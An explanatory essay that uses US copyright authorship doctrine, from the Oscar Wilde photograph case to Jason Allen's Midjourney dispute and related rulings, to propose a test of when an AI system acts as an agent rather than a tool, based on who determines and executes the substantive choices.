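# When an AI system is an agent rather than a tool, judged by who makes the substantive choices

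## The legal test and the question put to it

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a tool is usually a system that a person uses to carry out their own decisions, and an agent is a system that makes decisions and carries them out itself. The same program can be either. Someone who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a letter is using it as a tool, while someone who types "answer my landlord" and sends whatever comes back has let it decide most of what the letter says. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers draw the line differently because they variously consider whether the system acts on the world, whether anyone has authorised it, and whether it has aims of its own.

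US copyright law has an authorship test, which depends on who made the choices. Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and sell a work, and it belongs at first to the work's author. When a person makes a work with a machine, officials and judges therefore have to decide whether that person is its author. They ask whether a person or the machine conceived and executed the work's expressive elements, the features that make up its particular form. The same test could be applied to AI systems in general, including for tasks unrelated to art, as a criterion for telling an agent from a tool. No court or agency has adopted that criterion, and whether it works is an open question.

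### The question of 1965

Computers posed problems for the US Copyright Office early on. *The Evolution of Authorship* (Bridy, 2016) describes the Office's refusal to register a composition by the Datatron computer, whose program followed six rules, three of them drawn from a year of top-100 songs in *Variety* magazine. The Office cited no statutory basis for refusing, and Bridy thinks it assumed, without saying so, that authors are human. In fiscal year 1965, applicants claimed copyright in an abstract drawing and several compilations that computers had produced.

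Barbara Ringer, who headed the examiners, wrote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965) that the Office could not reject a work merely because a computer had played some part in making it. A typewriter is also a machine, and a typed manuscript can still be copyrighted. In the same year Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights (the official who runs the Office), gave the question its best-known form. He asked whether a person is fundamentally the author and the computer only "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine rather than a human "conceived and executed" the traditional elements of authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) repeats his wording.

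Ringer's version of the question is nearly identical, but she asked about "the creation" as a whole, while Kaminstein asked about elements such as literary, artistic or musical expression, selection, and arrangement. Under his version, a work can be human in some elements and mechanical in others. The U.S. Copyright Office treated a comic book this way in 2023, when it registered the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures but excluded the images that the image generator Midjourney had produced.

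The National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works, which Congress had set up, answered Kaminstein's question in 1978. Its *Final Report* describes the computer as "an inert instrument", comparable to a camera or a typewriter, which does only what people direct it to do, in the way they direct. If that is true of every computer, the machine never makes a choice. But the Commission based its answer on the machines of the day. It noted that computers able to create works independently did not yet exist, and it relied on a letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, for the view that the prospect was too speculative to consider. One of the Commission's own examples, a program that selects a series of notes and arranges them into a piece of music, is hard to reconcile with its conclusion, because the person who runs the program need not have chosen each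 note.

The U.S. Copyright Office returned to the question in 2025 and took the position that Kaminstein's analysis also holds for AI. Using AI merely to assist an author does not affect copyright, material generated entirely by AI gets none, and cases in between depend on their facts. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), states that copyright is available only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". The change of verb from "conceived" to "determined" is useful because, unlike conceiving something, settling which of several options is taken may not require a mind. One can therefore ask whether a machine did it without first deciding what machines are.

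### Ideas, expression and effort

An expressive element is a part of a work that its reader or viewer perceives, such as the exact wording, a particular line, the way the light falls, or the order of the scenes. An idea is the work's subject or purpose, stated generally enough that many different works would fit it. Copyright protects expressive elements but not ideas, which anyone may use.

In a law-review article of 2019, the copyright scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines*, borrow an illustration from Saint-Exupéry. The Little Prince orders a stranded aviator to draw him a sheep. The aviator draws one, and the boy is not its author, because his order would have fitted any sheep at all. Suppose he had specified the colour of the fleece, its length and curl, the roundness of the body and how far the eyes were open. Then he might have shared authorship with the man holding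 the pencil. He would have been the sole author only if the aviator had made no expressive choice of his own, which the two scholars think unlikely in a drawing by hand. So the boundary between idea and expression depends on detail, and an instruction can cross it by degrees. (Whether the text prompts that people type into image generators ever cross it is a live dispute.)

The amount of work a person put into something does not determine whether that person is its author. The Constitution allows Congress to protect the writings of "authors", and courts have long read that word as referring to origin. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over an AI-generated picture, cites the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist*, a case about a telephone directory, for the rule that copyright covers only those components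 of a work that are original to the author. It argues that supplying ideas and picking a favourite among the results does not make a person an author "regardless of the amount of effort". This is because a person can spend any amount of money or time on a work without determining anything about its form. A small contribution is enough if it is the person's own, and the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works quoted a federal appeals judge, Jerome Frank, as saying that even an artistically poor addition will do. The hours somebody spent steering an AI system are therefore weak evidence of how much that person determined.

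### The photograph of Oscar Wilde

Most of this comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's March 1884 decision in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*. Napoleon Sarony, a New York portrait photographer, photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882 and registered the picture as "Oscar Wilde, No. 18". A lithographic company copied it. The trial court awarded Sarony $600 for the plates and for 85,000 copies the company had sold or offered for sale.

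The company argued in its defence that a photograph has no author. It said that a painting embodies its painter's conception, while a photograph is "the mere mechanical reproduction" of some existing object. On this view, the inventors of the chemicals and the apparatus may have deserved patents, but the rest is manual operation, which can achieve accuracy at best.

The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin." The trial court had found that Sarony posed Wilde in front of the camera, selected and arranged the costume, draperies and other accessories, arranged Wilde to present graceful outlines, arranged the light and shade, and suggested and evoked Wilde's expression. Sarony produced the picture from this arrangement, which he made entirely himself. The justices held that these facts made him the picture's author.

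The opinion contains no theory of machines, but it is easy to supply a reason why these choices remained Sarony's when he used a camera. He had settled everything on the list before anyone exposed the plate. If he had turned Wilde's head to the left, the plate would have shown it that way. The picture varied with his choices, and the camera could not substitute another pose or costume. Optics and chemistry did fix the grain and the range of tones, but in much the same way for every sitter, so what made this portrait different from another taken with the same equipment came from Sarony.

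In 1879 the French jurist Eugène Pouillet set out, and then rejected, a subtler argument against treating photographers as authors, as Ginsburg and Budiardjo recount. The argument was that the photographer does think, but only before the execution. Once the apparatus is set up, he has no part in what happens, and the light, "a splendid but independent agent", does everything. Pouillet replied that the photographer's thought continues to direct the instrument, for example when he sets its distance from the subject to get sharpness or size. Both sides assumed that an author must take part in making the work as well as imagining it. They disagreed about whether a person can control a process that he does not physically perform.

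The ruling is narrower than its reputation. The company had claimed that all photography is mechanical, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed that this "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph" but did not decide the point. It stressed that a photographer who sues has to prove originality and conception, especially because nobody examines them before a copyright is granted. So the same camera could produce an authored portrait one day and perhaps an unauthored record the next, and only evidence about the particular picture would distinguish them. A criterion based on this case would probably classify uses of a system, and would be little help in classifying a system apart from its use.

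### Handing over the execution

Sarony apparently neither pressed the shutter nor chose the moment. Ginsburg and Budiardjo point to his cameraman's role and note that neither court considered whether the cameraman had contributed anything creative. An English case from the previous year shows why such a contribution would have mattered. In *Nottage v. Jackson*, which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed at length, the owners of a London photographic business arranged with the captain of the Australian cricketers for a team portrait and sent an employee out of town to take it. The owners registered themselves as the authors, but lost because the author was the employee. One judge, Brett, described the author as the effective cause of the picture, the person who had positioned the people and arranged the place where they were to be. Another, Bowen, in a passage that Ginsburg and Budiardjo quote,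 ruled out the man who pays, the man who contributes the machinery and the man who only forms the idea. The employee in *Nottage* had arranged the scene himself, whereas Sarony's cameraman had only recorded Sarony's arrangement.

Lawyers call a helper of the second kind an amanuensis, someone who writes down what another person dictates. The helper writes every word, but the speaker is still the author. American courts have applied the idea well beyond dictation. In *Andrien*, a federal appeals case of 1991, a man had compiled a map of a New Jersey seaside community from older maps and his own survey, and a printer drew the finished version. By his account, he stood practically at her elbow and directed the work in detail for weeks. The printer changed nothing of substance, and the court thought that his compilation had needed only simple transcription.

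The case closest to the use of a complicated machine is *Lindsay v. The Wrecked and Abandoned Vessel R.M.S. Titanic* (Baer, 1999). Alexander Lindsay planned a film of the *Titanic* wreck using high-powered underwater lights. He drew storyboards that fixed the camera angles and the order of shots, helped to design the light towers and built them, and briefed the submarine's crew every day on how to place and use them. He directed the filming from the ship above and screened the footage in the evening to check that he had the images he wanted. The companies he sued argued that he could not be the author of the footage because he had neither dived to the wreck nor held a camera. The judge wrote that this argument "does not hold water", since a director may be the author if he controls the lighting, the angles and the other details so closely that the final product duplicates his conception of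 it. The ruling deserves some caution as a precedent because the defendants had asked for dismissal, which required the judge to take Lindsay's account as true, and he remarked that it was too early to tell whether the facts would support it.

A producer named Geshwind commissioned fifteen seconds of computer animation simulating a flight over Japan and supplied a topographical map. He kept a right of approval, reviewed the sequence and made suggestions, some of which the animator ignored. The court held that the animator was the author. In *Lindsay*, the claim to authorship had succeeded for the time being, and Baer counted Lindsay's final say over the footage as a strong sign that he had not meant to share authorship with his cameramen. Geshwind could also withhold approval, but he lost. The most likely way to reconcile the two cases is that a veto does little to support a claim to authorship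 unless the person has already specified the result.

### Conception and controlled execution

Ginsburg and Budiardjo draw these cases together in a two-part account of authorship, which requires both conception and execution. Conception means forming a detailed creative plan, which is more than a general idea for a work. Execution means converting that plan into concrete form. A welder who builds a monumental sculpture from an artist's model is not its author, because the welder did not conceive it. Someone with a novel in mind but nothing on paper is not yet an author either, because the plan has not been executed. An author can have a helper carry out the plan, but must control the process by influencing both what the helper does and how the helper does it. A less developed plan or weaker influence over the process weakens the claim to authorship.

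Ginsburg and Budiardjo do not require a plan to predict the finished work exactly, which would be too strict, since Jackson Pollock could not have said where each drop of paint would land. Their best illustration is the photograph that a macaque named Naruto took of itself in Indonesia with David Slater's camera. There are two competing accounts of how this happened. In one, the monkey snatched the camera and began taking pictures, so Slater supplied only the equipment. In Slater's account, he framed the shot, set the lighting and perspective, and waited for a curious monkey to press the button. He did not know which monkey it would be or what face it would make, but most of the design was his, so his position resembles Sarony's. At the far end is the artist Agnieszka Kurant, who feeds coloured crystals to termites. The termites build mounds in her colours, but they determine the shape. Ginsburg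 and Budiardjo conclude that nobody is the author of the mounds, a third possibility that Kaminstein's question leaves out.

The two scholars were as firm about computers as the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works had been in 1978. They wrote in 2019 that even the most advanced machines are little more than "faithful agents" of the people who design or use them, because the machines run through processes that people designed and cannot form a creative plan. Everything a system does depends on its developer, meaning the person or company that built, programmed or trained it, but it does not follow that the developer chose any particular output. A person can write a chess program that beats him with moves he would never have found. The commission had already recognized that writing a program does not make someone the author of its output, any more than writing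 a novel makes someone the author of its translation.

Other scholars disagree about the remainder. Motoarcă, in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, argues that if the case law on authorship makes anyone the author, it is the AI itself, but that policy reasons favour leaving such works in the public domain for now. Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, argues that naming the program as author is unnecessary, though tempting when one person runs an unpredictably complicated program written by another. The courts have rejected machine authorship. In 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author a work in the first instance.

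This dispute is about ownership, so most of it doesn't bear on whether a system is a tool or an agent. Even if the law never treats a machine as an author, the program rather than the user may have chosen the shape of the result in a given case.

### Inventors need only conceive

Patent law treats the same two ingredients differently. The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) restates the courts' position that conception is "the touchstone of inventorship". An inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete and working invention, which means a particular solution rather than a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough that anyone of ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive experimentation. It then doesn't matter who builds it. Patent law has no equivalent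 of copyright's requirement of controlled execution, and the difference is sensible because two workshops that build the same well-described machine produce the same invention, whereas two painters who work from the same description produce different pictures.

Patent law thus supports the view that making the choices matters more than carrying them out. However, the USPTO's guidance describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", in the same class as laboratory equipment and research databases, and treats them as tools even when they "generate ideas". This label doesn't depend on the facts of a case, because only a natural person can be an inventor. Examiners must still ask whether the human conceived the invention, but the system remains a tool even if the answer is no. The rule is workable for a patent office but useless as a general test for tools, because it would give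 the same result whoever had made the choices.

Under the guidance, a person who wants to patent a new plant variety must have contributed to its creation, as well as noticing that it was unique and reproducing it. This bears on people who accept what a machine offers them, because recognising a good result is different from originating it, as Geshwind also found.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" is in use for at least three things, and the criterion needs to be kept apart from all of them.

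In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The law of agency governs what the agent can commit the principal to. Ginsburg and Budiardjo use the word in roughly this sense when they call the amanuensis the author's agent. Their usage is confusing here because their faithful agent makes no creative choices, and so counts as a tool when judged by who makes the substantive choices.

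In the software industry, an "AI agent" is a product that takes actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things, often in a long series and usually with a language model deciding on the next step. The name describes what the product can do, so it still applies when a person dictates every step and therefore makes the choices. People often contrast such products with tool AI, which works out and displays an answer and leaves any action to a person.

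Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean a being that acts for reasons. It wants something, believes that a certain action will bring it about, and acts for that reason. Whether any AI system is an agent in this sense depends on hard questions about belief and desire.

The criterion describes a role in a task, which a system could fill without legal authority, without being sold as an agent, and without having reasons in any demanding sense. It is attractive largely because evidence about who made which choice is often available when evidence about a machine's reasons is not. But someone who thinks that agency just is acting for reasons will reply that the criterion measures something else and should not be called a test of agency.

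### The criterion

A system acts as an agent in a task to the extent that it, rather than its user (the person who gives it the task), makes and carries out the substantive choices. A substantive choice is one that changes the result in a way that matters for that kind of task. The criterion uses substantive choices where copyright uses expressive elements, because expression is the wrong unit for most of what AI systems do. In a bank transfer, for example, the amount and the recipient matter far more than the phrasing. Applying the criterion takes four steps.

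1. List the substantive choices in the task.
2. For each one, ask who determined it, that is, who settled which option was taken.
3. For each one, ask who executed it, that is, who carried the chosen option out.
4. For each one that the user did not determine, ask whether the user could foresee it or overrule it.

Suppose an office manager tells an AI system to arrange a farewell lunch on Friday, near the office, for under $400. The substantive choices include the day, the budget, the restaurant, the hour and the menu. The typeface of the invitation is probably not one of them, although it might be for a wedding. The manager chose the day and the budget. The system chose the restaurant, the hour and the menu, and made the booking. The manager could foresee that it would choose a restaurant nearby, but not which one, and she could cancel until Thursday. The system was therefore an agent with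 respect to the restaurant, the hour and the menu, but merely carried out her choice of day. A single verdict on the system would require weighing these choices against each other. The menu may matter more than the hour, for example, but the criterion provides no weights for comparing them.

The second step can have more than two answers. If every invitation from the system carries the same logo, the system's developer made that choice. Some features may not be anyone's choice. If the system picked at random between two restaurants it had scored equally, the choice was certainly not the manager's, but it would be a stretch to credit the system with it. The termite mounds show that the law can work even when a feature is attributed to nobody. A classification with only "user" and "system" as options will hide such cases.

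The fourth step is needed because the second can mislead. A user who foresees a choice and lets it stand has arguably made it, or at least shares in it, while a user who can neither foresee nor undo it has not made it. But neither foresight nor a veto is decisive. Slater planned the picture even though he could not foresee the monkey's expression, and Geshwind had a right of approval over the film but did not make it. Foresight and veto are best treated as evidence of how much of a choice was the user's. That evidence is stronger when the user actually looked, as Lindsay did every evening, and a right to cancel should count for very little if nobody has time to exercise it.

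Determining and executing can each fall to the user or to something else, which gives four combinations.

| | The user executes | Something else executes |
|---|---|---|
| **The user determines** | Pen: the writer chooses the words and forms the letters | Plotter: the draughtsman specifies the lines and the machine draws them |
| **Something else determines** | Adviser: a tailor says which suit to wear and the customer puts it on | Delegate: a caterer with a date and a budget plans the dinner and cooks it |

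A pen and a plotter are both tools by this criterion, however much machinery the plotter contains. Sarony's cameraman and Andrien's printer were also tools in this sense, since others made the substantive choices. The caterer is an agent, as was the photographer who went to meet the cricketers.

An adviser is a hard case because the definition requires a system to both determine the choices and carry them out, and an adviser does only the first. If the customer weighs the advice and could easily have gone the other way, it seems right to say that he decided. If he does whatever he is told, he is carrying out somebody else's plan, like the stenographer, and the fact that he carries it out is poor evidence that he controls it. Who carried out the plan would be irrelevant under patent law, which is concerned only with conception, but would matter under copyright law. Under the criterion as stated,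 a system whose advice is always followed is less than a full agent, which may be a mistake.

AI systems are harder to classify than a pen or a caterer, whose roles everyone knows beforehand. AI systems move between the four positions, sometimes within a single task, and the record of who decided what is often incomplete. The seven cases below, from law, philosophy, AI safety and measurement, test whether the classification is usable despite these difficulties.

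## Jason Allen's Midjourney picture

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of an opera on a grand stage. He had made it largely by typing prompts into the image generator Midjourney. The prize outraged artists around the world, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register Allen's copyright, and he sued. The two sides agree about most of what he did but disagree about whether it determined what the picture looks like, which is what the second step of the criterion is meant to establish.

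### At least 624 prompts

*Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024) gives Allen's account of how the picture came about. He imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in front of a large round window. He typed a description, and about a minute later Midjourney returned four images. He checked which of his instructions had shown up in them, reworded the prompt and ran it again. He did this 624 times, noting how each word and its position in the prompt affected the images, until he was "somewhat satisfied" with a set of four. Then he enlarged and retouched the images, finished three of them and chose one.

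His lawyers estimated the time at 114.4 hours by adding 624 one-minute waits to 624 reviews, which they assumed took ten minutes each.

Allen's application, in September 2022, named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from the press that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. He declined, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, and instead gave a general description, saying the prompts covered the subject, the type of scene, the genre, the tone, how lifelike the image should be, the use of colour, the composition, and the style or era. As a result, nobody outside Allen's side can compare the final prompt with the picture. The dresses, the helmets and the window appear in his complaint, filed two years later, and a judge reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only what the agency had before it.

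The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more on reconsideration, the last time on September 5, 2023, according to the chronology in McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. It would consider registering what Allen had added himself if he disclaimed the image Midjourney produced, but he refused. He sued in the federal district court in Colorado in September 2024 and moved for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in August 2025. The Office filed its own motion in January 2026, and Allen answered it in February. McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on July 7, 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

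### From noise to a picture

Midjourney uses a diffusion model, which engineers train on a very large number of captioned pictures. They add increasing amounts of random noise to each picture until nothing recognisable is left, and adjust the model until it can estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, the program reverses the process. It starts from pure noise, estimates which part to remove, removes a little, and repeats this many times. The prompt, converted into numbers, affects the estimate at every step and pushes the result toward the sort of picture usually captioned with such words.

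The finished image is a function G(c, s, z) of the prompt c, settings s such as the shape of the frame, and the starting noise z. The user supplies c and s, and the program draws z at random. Each draw gives a different picture, so the prompt only narrows the result to a range of pictures, and the noise determines which one the user gets. Some generators let the user fix the noise by entering a number called a seed, so that the same prompt returns the same picture. The user still hasn't designed the details, because nobody can tell what a given seed will produce without running the program.

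This gives a fairly practical way to find out who determined what. The prompt did not determine the features that vary when only the noise changes. A phrase in the prompt influenced the features that vary when only that phrase changes. Features that stay the same in both cases probably come from the model's training or from its developer.

### Prompts as ideas

The U.S. Copyright Office's case against Allen begins with the distinction between ideas and expression. Its March 2023 guidance compared prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a program for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare will get one, but the program chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. In its 2026 brief, the Office treats Allen's prompts the same way. "Renaissance art" names a style that thousands of different pictures would fit.

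If prompts convey only ideas, something else has to supply the rest. On this point the Office relies on Midjourney's manual, which recommends short, simple sentences and discourages long lists. The manual warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and that "anything you leave out will be randomized". In one of the Office's examples, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four rabbits, several with their ears up, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. In another, a much longer prompt asked for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. The result had a generic science-fiction interior, no elderly woman, and a viewscreen that the prompt had not described.

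The best-known example is the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green glaze), which produced twelve images. All show a green ceramic owl that could hold water, but they differ in the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green, the colour of the eyes and nearly everything else. The prompt stayed the same and only the noise changed, so the images are good evidence about that prompt. They are weaker evidence about Allen's prompts, which were presumably longer than three words. The Office replies that any written description of a complex image leaves out important elements. This is also true of a film director's instructions to a cameraman, so it can't settle the matter alone. It is more damaging to Allen's case that he never told the Office he had specified the number of people, the particular dresses, the content of the background or the position of the lights.

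Allen approved the final picture, but the Office denies that approval can make him its author. An art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one has not painted anything. The Office cites two appeals cases in support. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what a piece of software should do and how it should sort the data, and the court held that she was not an author of the code. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that he was not an author either. The second case is harder for Allen, because the builder had at least settled some of the layout in his sketch.

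### Repetition and control

Allen cites his 624 prompts as proof that he closely directed the picture, while the Copyright Office takes them as evidence that he had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something he liked.

A rough calculation supports the Office's position. Suppose one image in a thousand would have satisfied Allen, and his wording made no difference to the odds. At four images per prompt, he saw about 2,500 images. The chance that at least one would satisfy him is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92%. So a person who had no influence over the machine and just kept pressing the button would very probably have got a picture he liked. We would expect a good result after many attempts whether or not the person controlled the machine.

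By Allen's account, he learned which words worked and developed a technique for writing prompts, which would have improved his odds of getting a picture he wanted. The Office says that nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. That may be right about the program, but the Office overlooks that Allen wrote the last prompt knowing what the earlier ones had produced. The Office also says that Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, which is a little too strong. Its own brief describes Midjourney's "variations" feature, which he used to pick an image and get four more that resembled it in style and composition, so his choice did carry over into the next set.

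Allen's complaint partly weakens his case. In it, he says that Midjourney "simply executed the detailed guidance" he gave, but also that the program left out elements he had asked for and sometimes did not follow his instructions at all. His lawyers compare him to a director whose cameraman cannot get the shot after hundreds of takes, and they note that the record for a film scene is 148. But a director in that position has lost control of the shot, and the lawyers concede that he would probably replace the cameraman. Lindsay's work on his *Titanic* footage is a better example of control, because his instructions for the next day could change one angle or light and leave the others as they were, while Allen had no comparable way in 2022 to change one dress in his picture.

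To judge who made the substantive choices, it is more useful to ask whether a changed instruction produced the change the user wanted, and only that change, than to count attempts.

### Accidents, shells and selection

Allen's best argument is that artists can own results they did not foresee. Photographers, for example, do not have to prove that they intended a bird in the corner of a picture to own it. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that Allen's motion called unforeseen results "a cornerstone of copyrightable works" and accused the Office of policing artists' methods. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court requires little creativity and that his picture had won a prize.

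The Office found that much of the picture's originality wasn't Allen's, not that the picture was unoriginal or dull, so the prize is irrelevant. It answers the argument about chance by saying that randomness does not bar registration but is evidence of how much the user left to the machine. It adds that a photographer's copyright has never covered everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), which Allen cites, the photograph showed a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The court held that the copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried or the church, because the photographer had created none of these.

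This answer is fair but incomplete. A photographer who catches an unexpected face has usually still chosen the place, the lens, the framing and roughly the moment. But photographs get little legal scrutiny. Many phone snapshots involve hardly any of these decisions, and the phone's software sets the focus and exposure, yet people assume they own the results. Allen's complaint of a double standard therefore has some force, although the remedy could as easily be to treat snapshots more strictly as to treat prompts more generously.

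He also argues that an artist may adopt an accident. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings copied from old paintings, a federal appeals court imagined a copyist whose hand slips because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. The court wrote that after producing a variation by accident, "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it". The Office replies that the remark was not needed for the decision, and that it concerns a person's own marks, deliberate or not. On this view, an engraver whose hand slips has still made the line, while Allen wants to adopt lines he did not make. In his motion, Allen concedes that picking out one shell on a beach may not make it yours.

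Copyright law recognises that selection is creative in some settings. A person who chooses and arranges the poems in an anthology has a copyright in the arrangement, even though others wrote the poems. That person determines how the poems relate to one another. Choosing one picture out of 2,496 determines much less. The choice conveys about as much information as the answers to eleven yes-or-no questions (log₂ 2,496 ≈ 11.3), and it doesn't change any feature of the picture.

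The arguments about chance also show how the legal question differs from the question of whether Midjourney was an agent. To refuse Allen, the Office needs to show only that he did not determine the dresses and the light, not that Midjourney did. The Office's Review Board, which made the final refusal, attributed most of the expressive elements to "outside forces such as Midjourney's training data and the initial 'noise'", and its decision doesn't depend on how much each contributed. But under the criterion, a system acts as an agent only if it made the choice itself. It isn't enough that the user didn't, since a roulette wheel also produces results that the gambler did not pick. Midjourney contributes more than a wheel does, because it turns noise into a scene with plausible figures and consistent light. However, the picture alone doesn't reveal how much of a particular dress is due to the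 model and how much to the initial noise. The case is therefore better evidence that Allen was not fully the author than that Midjourney was an agent.

### The academic case for prompters

Some law professors side with Allen. One of them, Edward Lee, filed a brief supporting him in September 2025 (listed on *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a page kept by the lawyers in another AI copyright case). Lee had argued in *Prompting Progress* (2024) that people who use AI generators creatively can be authors of what they make. Mark Lemley is more ambivalent in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024). He thinks the creative part of such work increasingly lies in asking for the right thing, and that copyright is badly suited to rewarding this because it protects expression but not ideas.

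One can argue that some prompters are authors without claiming that all of them are. The argument can start from the Little Prince's request for a drawing of a sheep, which someone more particular could have specified in detail. If a prompt of several hundred words fixes where each figure stands, what she wears and where the light falls, and the program complies, it is hard to see why the words are still only an idea. If Pollock did not have to foresee exactly how his paintings would look, the prompt's writer does not have to foresee the picture exactly either.

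In its 2025 report the Office concluded that prompts alone are not enough for authorship because, as quoted in IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". Its evidence was largely that the outputs are unpredictable, but that is a fact about particular programs and can change. An argument from principle would have to show that the prompter contributes only ideas even when a program reliably follows instructions. *Andrien*, where the printer followed the directions of the man beside her, suggests otherwise.

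### Splitting the picture into elements

The dispute looks less stark when one considers the picture element by element rather than asking who made it. The division below is based on what Allen told the Office. Based on his complaint, some details would move from the second row to the first.

| Element | Who determined it | Who executed it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, genre, tone, era, general use of colour | Allen | Midjourney |
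| Number of people, particular dresses, background, position of the lights | Midjourney's model and the starting noise | Midjourney |
| Which candidate image to keep | Allen | Allen |
| Retouching of flaws | Allen | Allen, using Photoshop |

Midjourney was a tool in the choice of genre and, if we credit the model with what it made from the noise, an agent in the choice of dresses. Photoshop was a tool throughout. Allen also enlarged the picture with a program called Gigapixel AI, and the Copyright Office's final decision left open who was responsible for what that program added.

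The Office treated *Zarya of the Dawn* in much the same way, registering the comic book without its Midjourney images. Kristina Kashtanova had made those images by trial and error, using what they called "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". When the Office learned how the images were made, it began proceedings to cancel an earlier, unrestricted registration. It also said that Kashtanova's own edits to individual images could qualify. The Office says it has registered thousands of works that people made with AI. Applicants need only describe briefly what is new and what is excluded, and don't have to say what proportion came from the AI.

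The Copyright Office can register some parts of a work and exclude others, so it never has to decide whether Allen or Midjourney contributed more. Its decisions therefore don't establish how much weight each choice should get, which the criterion would need for a single verdict.

### From no human author to thirty-five edits

Stephen Thaler is at one end of the scale. According to the law firm Reed Smith, he applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author and stated that it was "created autonomously by machine". He claimed no contribution of his own. His lawyers argued that the Copyright Act nowhere requires a human creator and has long let corporations count as authors. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. IP & Media Law Updates stresses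 that the appeals court expressly left open how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool, so the ruling has little bearing on Allen's case. It does not even establish that the Creativity Machine determined the image, because nobody disputed what Thaler wrote on the form.

British law would have handled Thaler's picture differently. Since 1988 it has deemed the author of a computer-generated work to be the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. This rule gives the work an owner without anyone having to find out who chose what.

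*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is toward the other end. It shows a woman's face with spaghetti for hair and a slice of cheese melting on it. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, made it in 2024 entirely out of AI-generated material. He began with one generated image and then used inpainting about 35 times, each time marking a region, describing what should be there and having the program regenerate only that region. The Office at first refused to register the picture. In January 2025, after Keirsey submitted a time-lapse video of the process, it registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

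Keirsey made far fewer attempts than Allen and got further. Each time he accepted an edit, he settled what would occupy one part of the picture and could move on without losing it. The program still determined the details inside each region, which is presumably why the registration covers the arrangement, as with the anthology, and not the strands of spaghetti.

A newer lawsuit falls between Allen's position and Keirsey's. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had a program render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result several times, and in May 2026 Sahni's side sued in California. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that these facts may be stronger than Allen's, because Sahni's own photograph remains visible in the result. Sahni chose the building, the framing and the named style, and the program determined the brushstrokes. It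 is harder to decide which of these matters more in a picture whose whole appeal may be the brushstrokes.

### The same facts in other courts

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave prompting much more weight. In *Li v. Liu*, the plaintiff had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, another diffusion program, and the defendant had used it online without permission. The court held that Li was the picture's author. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, listed things to keep out of the picture, set the technical parameters, and adjusted the first result. The judges treated the program as a tool and awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70.

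An American examiner could have described the same steps as ideas followed by approval. The disagreement is partly about law, since the Beijing court asked whether the picture reflected Li's intellectual investment, a looser standard than control over each expressive element. But Li also had better evidence than Allen, because Li could show the court that changing a prompt or a parameter changed the picture. This is the second half of the experiment described above. It shows that Li's choices made a difference, but not that they settled everything, and the Office's twelve owls show how much can remain undecided.

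A later Chinese ruling reached the opposite result. A designer named Feng had used Midjourney to make images of a children's chair with butterfly wings, and sued a company that sold similar chairs. The court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, refused copyright protection. Feng could not produce the original records of the process or get the program to generate the same images again. An Italian court seems to have reasoned similarly in November 2026. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that a ChatGPT session did not persuade a judge in Genoa that the people behind a cast of AI-generated meme characters had authored them.

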